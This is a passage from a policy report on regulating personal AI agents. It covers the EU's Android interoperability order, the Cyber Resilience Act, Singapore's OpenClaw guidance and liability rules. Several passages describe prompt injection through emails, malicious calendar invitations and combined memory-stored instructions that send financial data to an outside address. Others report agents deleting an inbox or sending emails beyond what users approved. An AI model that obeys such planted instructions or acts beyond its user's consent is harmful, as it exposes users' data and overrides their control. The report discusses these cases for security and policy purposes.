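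| Singapore's framework and OpenClaw case study, 2026 | No | Nobody | Access to the device and vetting of skills |
| US work on agent standards, 2026 | No | Nobody | Disclosure to websites |
| EU product liability directive, December 2026 | Yes, through national laws | Commercial makers of software | Liability |
| US SAFE AI Act | No, it is a discussion draft | AI developers, if it passes | Liability |

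### What the EU order opens on Android

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU competition law for "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses can hardly avoid. Article 6(7) requires them to give rivals free access to the operating system features that their own services use. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission issued an interoperability order applying this rule to AI assistants on Android.

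The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that Gemini could do things on an Android phone that a user-installed assistant could not, such as operate other apps. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, had argued that rivals would not get equal access without regulation. The Commission's order covers 11 features, five of which would matter most to an assistant rescheduling a meeting.

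| Feature | What a rival assistant could do | Can Google require a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Structured integration with apps | Use the calendar app's own function for scheduling a meeting | Yes |
| Central access to app data | Search mail and calendar data that the apps have agreed to share | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate the mail app in a separate window, as a person would | Yes |
| Ambient data | Read the colleague's message from the screen or listen through the microphone | No |
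| Background execution | Finish the job while the user does something else | No |

The other six cover starting an assistant by voice or with the home button, unprompted suggestions, phone settings and AI models that run on the phone. All of them require the user's consent. For structured integration, an app's developer also chooses which tasks to offer, but Google must include Gmail and Calendar. Such functions would no longer be restricted to privileged system apps, as they are in Android 16.

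Google must build all this into Android 18 by August 1, 2027. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. It can't charge for access, and when it adds something to one of the 11 features for Gemini, it must give rivals the addition at the same time. It also can't impose "unnecessarily cumbersome settings" on them. Apple's rows of red buttons, from which Siri is exempt, might violate such a rule, but the order applies only to Android.

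The order is binding. This type of procedure can't lead to a fine, although a separate case for breaking the DMA can, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google announced an appeal on September 29. Google's competition director said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*.

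### Google writes the conditions

Google may restrict five of the features to assistants with a certificate: the first three in the table, plus unprompted suggestions and control of phone settings. It must publish draft conditions by February 1, 2027, and final ones by May 1, and applicants must get an answer within four weeks. Independent certifiers can also assess applicants. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) adds that Google's own services must meet the same conditions and that users can waive the certificate for a particular assistant on their own phone.

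The European Commission opened the control point, but Google will write much of the safety norm that applies there. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that this gives Google too much discretion. One condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which the Commission can't check as easily as whether Google has opened an interface. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause immediate harm, but the decision doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be.

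The Commission was stricter with Apple in an earlier decision about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. It told Apple that a gatekeeper can't use distrust as a reason to exclude others, since nobody outside the company can verify trust. Wolters Kluwer sees a contradiction, but suggests that the Commission may consider agents riskier than connected devices. That distinction seems reasonable because an agent, unlike headphones, could follow instructions in a stranger's email.

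Certification could be difficult for a volunteer project because Google may require developers to keep up with new kinds of attack and to have procedures for monitoring their assistant's resilience, which takes staff. A small open project may be able to use the restricted features only if users exercise their right to waive the certificate.

### Google's warning

Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) set out Google's detailed objections in August, in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They object most strongly to the features that need no certificate. They write that "continuous, hidden background access to microphones and screens" is exactly what malware authors want, and that the order would make Google give any app that access.

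The Commission answers that rivals will get microphone and screen access under the same conditions of user consent and awareness as Google, which makes the word "hidden" look exaggerated. Bologa reports that the Commission refused Google's request to restrict these features but left Google free to ask again. Applying the same conditions to everyone addresses unfairness better than danger, because a dishonest developer could still misuse the access. Consent is also weak protection if people approve excessive requests as readily as they did in Yan's experiment.

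Google also argues that the waiver would help scammers, who could talk a victim through it over the phone. A delay like the 24-hour wait for apps from unverified Android developers might reduce that risk, but Google would have to show that the delay was necessary, since the order forbids needless friction.

Kleidermacher and Liderman's third complaint is that outside certifiers could approve an assistant "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". They want Google to keep the final say over approving, suspending and revoking certificates. According to Wolters Kluwer, however, under the decision Google approves the certifiers, can revoke any certificate and chooses the body that hears appeals. If that is right, Google already has much of the control it is asking for.

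Some of Google's evidence is weaker than it seems. The post cites $442 billion in scam losses in one year, which shows that fraud is a serious problem but not that rival assistants would add to it. Several of the twelve outside experts who signed the post work for companies that test or certify products, so they know the subject well but could also gain business from stricter certification.

Google's first response, *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, makes a better argument, that phone makers currently check the assistants they build deeply into their devices and the order would give others the same access without that check. But an assistant without a phone maker as a partner can't get that access now, however safe it is, and this is the disadvantage the Commission set out to remove.

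The International Center for Law & Economics' *Europe's Privacy Paradox* compares the order with another that the Commission issued the same day. The other order requires a company to pass a screening and an independent audit before it receives Google's anonymised search data, and yearly audits after that, while an assistant mainly needs the user's consent to read a named person's screen as it changes. The comparison leaves out the certificates for the five restricted features, but it is a fair criticism of the rules for ambient data.

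### Testing a security objection

Colville (2026), in *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy*, argues that companies with closed platforms use security to defend their market power. He describes hearing a passionate defence of Google's position at a Brussels privacy conference from a speaker who turned out to be from Apple. Apple had also filed legal objections to the draft measures, even though the measures bound only Google.

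Colville points out that desktop systems such as macOS have given outside software deep access to the system for decades without a general collapse of security. This is good evidence about ordinary programs but weaker evidence about agents. Three months after he wrote, the dispute over Muse and a journalist's messages led Apple to tighten access on macOS too.

He wants independent experts to assess the risks. Bologa agrees, and adds that an assessment must be able to confirm an objection as well as reject it. A company's commercial interest is a reason to check its claim, but doesn't make the claim false. For an assistant that rearranges meetings, her tests would be a malicious invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service, and a calendar permission that the user has withdrawn. She would run the same tests on Google's assistant.

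This approach is better than arguing about motives and could settle some of the dispute. If the malicious invitation worked on Gemini and all its rivals, Google would have shown a real danger but no reason to exempt itself. If it worked only on the rivals, Google's case for strict conditions would be much stronger. A passing result would have to expire quickly, however, because attackers adapt and developers often replace the model inside an assistant.

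The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, may already be gathering useful evidence. It has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, with one set of questions about safety and security. Bologa wants Google's conditions to reflect what the office learns, but the findings would have to come soon to influence the draft due in February.

### Secure defaults under the Cyber Resilience Act

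The DMA order concerns what a phone must let an agent do, while the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) regulates the security of the agent itself. The CRA covers "products with digital elements", including software that connects to a device or network. It applies to any company selling in the EU, wherever that company is based, according to Steptoe's *CRA Countdown*.

The CRA is much broader than the earlier device laws, which mostly set a few specific rules, such as the ban on shared passwords. Makers must assess the risks of their product, release it without known exploitable flaws, give it a secure default configuration and normally fix security problems for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

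Most of these duties start on December 11, 2027, but reporting started on September 11, 2026. According to Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), a maker has 24 hours to send an early warning through a central EU platform after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Greenbone, which sells security software, also cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the act.

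A commercial agent that people install on a laptop is clearly a product under the act. An agent that runs in a data centre is a less straightforward case. The act covers remote processing that the maker designed and that its product needs to work, so it probably covers Muse's Mac app and the servers behind it. A service that people use only through a website generally falls outside the act.

The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems to cover prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions in a stranger's email. If so, a company might have to report a real attack even if its own policy, like OpenClaw's, doesn't treat prompt injection alone as a bug. But makers can rarely patch this weakness, so the act's rule against releasing products with known exploitable flaws could be hard to apply to any agent that reads email.

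The duty to provide a secure default configuration is easier to apply. An inspector could install an agent and see whether it runs commands without asking permission or using a sandbox. The maker of a commercial product with OpenClaw's settings would have to justify them in its risk assessment. It might argue that people buy the product for its broad access, but no court seems to have decided how much that argument can justify.

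### Would the CRA cover OpenClaw's foundation?

The CRA puts lighter duties on an "open-source software steward". This is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and helps keep it viable. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some exploited flaws and serious incidents. It doesn't have to meet the full product requirements, and authorities can't fine it for breaking the act.

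| Question | What is known about the OpenClaw Foundation |
|---|---|
| Is it a legal entity that supports the software over time? | Yes, it is a nonprofit with a full-time team |
| Do others use the software commercially? | Yes, Nvidia and Tencent are among the companies that have adapted it |
| Does it sell the software? | No, it sells nothing and relies on donations |
| Could the donations still count as commercial income? | Probably not, if the foundation spends them on its nonprofit aims |

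The foundation therefore looks like a steward. Company donations do not by themselves make a project commercial under the act, but the foundation's status could change if it began selling support for a profit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* lists steward status among the concerns that the Commission's July 2026 guidance left unresolved for an industry coalition.

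A steward's duties begin later than a manufacturer's. According to *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, reporting has been compulsory for manufacturers since September but will cover stewards only "once applicable", which appears to mean December 2027. Even then, the foundation could keep OpenClaw's sandbox off by default, because the requirement for secure defaults applies to manufacturers.

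Companies that build on OpenClaw will have less freedom, because a company that sells a version under its own name counts as the manufacturer and must take care that the parts it didn't write are secure. Some may find it cheaper to pay for safer defaults in OpenClaw itself than to maintain their own changes. So far, OpenClaw's backers haven't changed those defaults.

The act is also unlikely to determine who vets skills. Merely hosting open-source software in a public repository doesn't count as supplying it commercially, so ClawHub probably has no duty to check what it lists. Many malicious skills are plain-language instructions, and it isn't clear that a law about software covers them.

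### Singapore's recommended settings

Singapore has given the most practical advice. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026 and applied it to OpenClaw in May. The resulting case study, *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), is also voluntary and draws on the experience of government agencies and companies that had tried the software, including Microsoft and Tencent. It recommends several settings that would change how an agent reschedules a meeting.

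| IMDA's advice | Effect on the meeting agent |
|---|---|
| Run it on a separate device or cloud machine | It can't open the files on the user's main laptop |
| Use several agents with narrow jobs | The one that handles the calendar can't touch the user's coding projects |
| Give it its own accounts | The user can share a calendar with it instead of handing over a personal login |
| Keep real credentials out of its reach | It sends a placeholder, and a separate program inserts the real login token |
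| Send outgoing connections through a filter | It can contact the calendar service but not an unfamiliar website |
| Enforce approvals outside the model | A message that needs approval can't go out until the user agrees, whatever the model decides |

IMDA warns that an ordinary container may not isolate an agent well enough by itself. It advises users to test their protections by asking the agent to do something forbidden. For example, someone who tells OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" should see a preview and a request for approval before it deletes anything. The advice to enforce approvals outside the model is sound, because Summer Yue's instruction to confirm first did not protect her inbox.

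IMDA recommends using only skills with public source code, a known publisher or verifiable records of how they were built. This would exclude many anonymous uploads, but not skills in which a reputable author has made a mistake. IMDA also warns about instructions that look harmless separately but are harmful together. For example, one might tell the agent to gather financial data in a single place, and another, stored in its memory weeks later, might tell it to back up any such collection to an outside address.

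Together, these settings would make OpenClaw much safer, but they are a lot to expect of an ordinary user. IMDA also advises against giving OpenClaw sensitive data such as financial information and passwords. A personal mailbox usually contains both, so a user who followed this advice strictly could hardly let the agent read their mail.

IMDA says users should accept the risks deliberately and not because of "default configurations that were overlooked". But its guidance lets OpenClaw choose the defaults, so it mostly helps users who are willing to read it. OpenClaw 2.0, released three months later, still had sandboxing and approval prompts off by default.

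### China's restrictions and US standards

In March 2026 China used its power over state workplaces to restrict OpenClaw, telling state agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, not to install it on office computers. At about the same time, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies to businesses that built on it. The two policies conflict less than they appear to, because China's leaders can want an industry based on agents without wanting agents to have access to government files.

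A government can quickly impose such an order on bodies it controls, as the US did with its directive on federal agencies' email. Such orders protect sensitive institutions but don't cover people running OpenClaw at home. Chinese authorities also published security guidance that month for users, cloud providers and developers.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026. Part of it covers how an agent proves its identity and what its user has authorised it to do. This could help shops recognise a customer's agent, but NIST can't make anyone adopt a standard. Its standards could become binding, as part of the UK's code for connected devices did, if a law or a large customer such as the federal government required them.

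### Who pays when an agent does harm

The most direct US proposal on liability is the SAFE AI Act. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

By Anderson's reasoning, such liability would give developers more reason to prevent harm to strangers. But because the draft focuses on third parties, it may leave out the user, who is the person most likely to lose something. If a hostile email makes an agent send out its user's calendar, the third parties are the people whose appointments appear in it, while the user is the agent maker's customer.

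Responsibility is also harder to assign when different parties supply the model and the agent. OpenClaw, for example, can run on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. An attack might succeed because the model followed instructions in an email and OpenClaw had no sandbox to limit the damage. A rule that holds only the model's developer liable would give OpenClaw's maintainers no reason to change its defaults. The rule might instead lead model companies to refuse service to agents with weak protections, which would give those companies another way to control agents.

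A broader EU directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, and national laws must apply this to products sold from December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation for damage caused by a defect without proving that the maker was careless. That damage can include the destruction of private data, so a family might have a claim if an agent wiped its photos. A data leak alone does not count, and the directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

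Data-protection law covers leaks, but mainly when an organisation handles the data. It applies to Meta when Muse processes a European's mail on Meta's servers. It fits OpenClaw poorly, because the foundation never receives the mail that an agent reads on a user's own computer, and the law largely exempts what people do with data in their private lives.

No consumer-protection or data-protection authority seems to have completed a case about harm from a personal agent, so the closest precedents involve other products. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The FTC's case against FrostWire is more relevant to default settings, since the agency treated exposing private files by default as unfair even in a free app.

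An early case might depend on what a user agreed to. Bologa cites a researcher who reported in *Nature* that ChatGPT sent emails from the researcher's account after being told only to "continue". She argues that such a click or word doesn't end a company's data-protection duties. A regulator could agree without deciding whether the model was safe. It would only need to ask whether a reasonable person would have understood "continue" to mean "send".

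### Two EU laws and one control point

The EU's Digital Markets Act makes Google open Android to outside assistants, while the Cyber Resilience Act expects operating system makers to leave attackers as few ways in as possible. The testing company DEKRA, which Kleidermacher and Liderman quote, calls this a direct conflict.

The DMA and the CRA can legally coexist. The DMA allows a gatekeeper to take measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect its system's integrity. It also requires gatekeepers to obey privacy and cybersecurity law while they open their platforms. A rival that sells an assistant in the EU has its own duties under the CRA, so security isn't supposed to depend on Google alone.

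Google must open the features by August 1, 2027, but the CRA's main duties don't begin until December 11 that year. For at least four months, a company could offer an assistant that uses the microphone and screen without a certificate or the secure defaults that the CRA will require. An assistant from a nonprofit open project could stay outside those requirements indefinitely. Privacy law would still apply to companies that collect the data, but authorities usually enforce it after something has gone wrong.

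A platform vendor can also avoid opening a feature by not offering it. In June 2026, Apple announced that it would not release its latest Siri update in Europe, and blamed the Commission for refusing to work on solutions that protected privacy and security. Colville suspects that Apple hopes unhappy customers will pressure the Commission. He thinks Apple had the same hope when it delayed live translation for its AirPods, which it eventually released in the EU.
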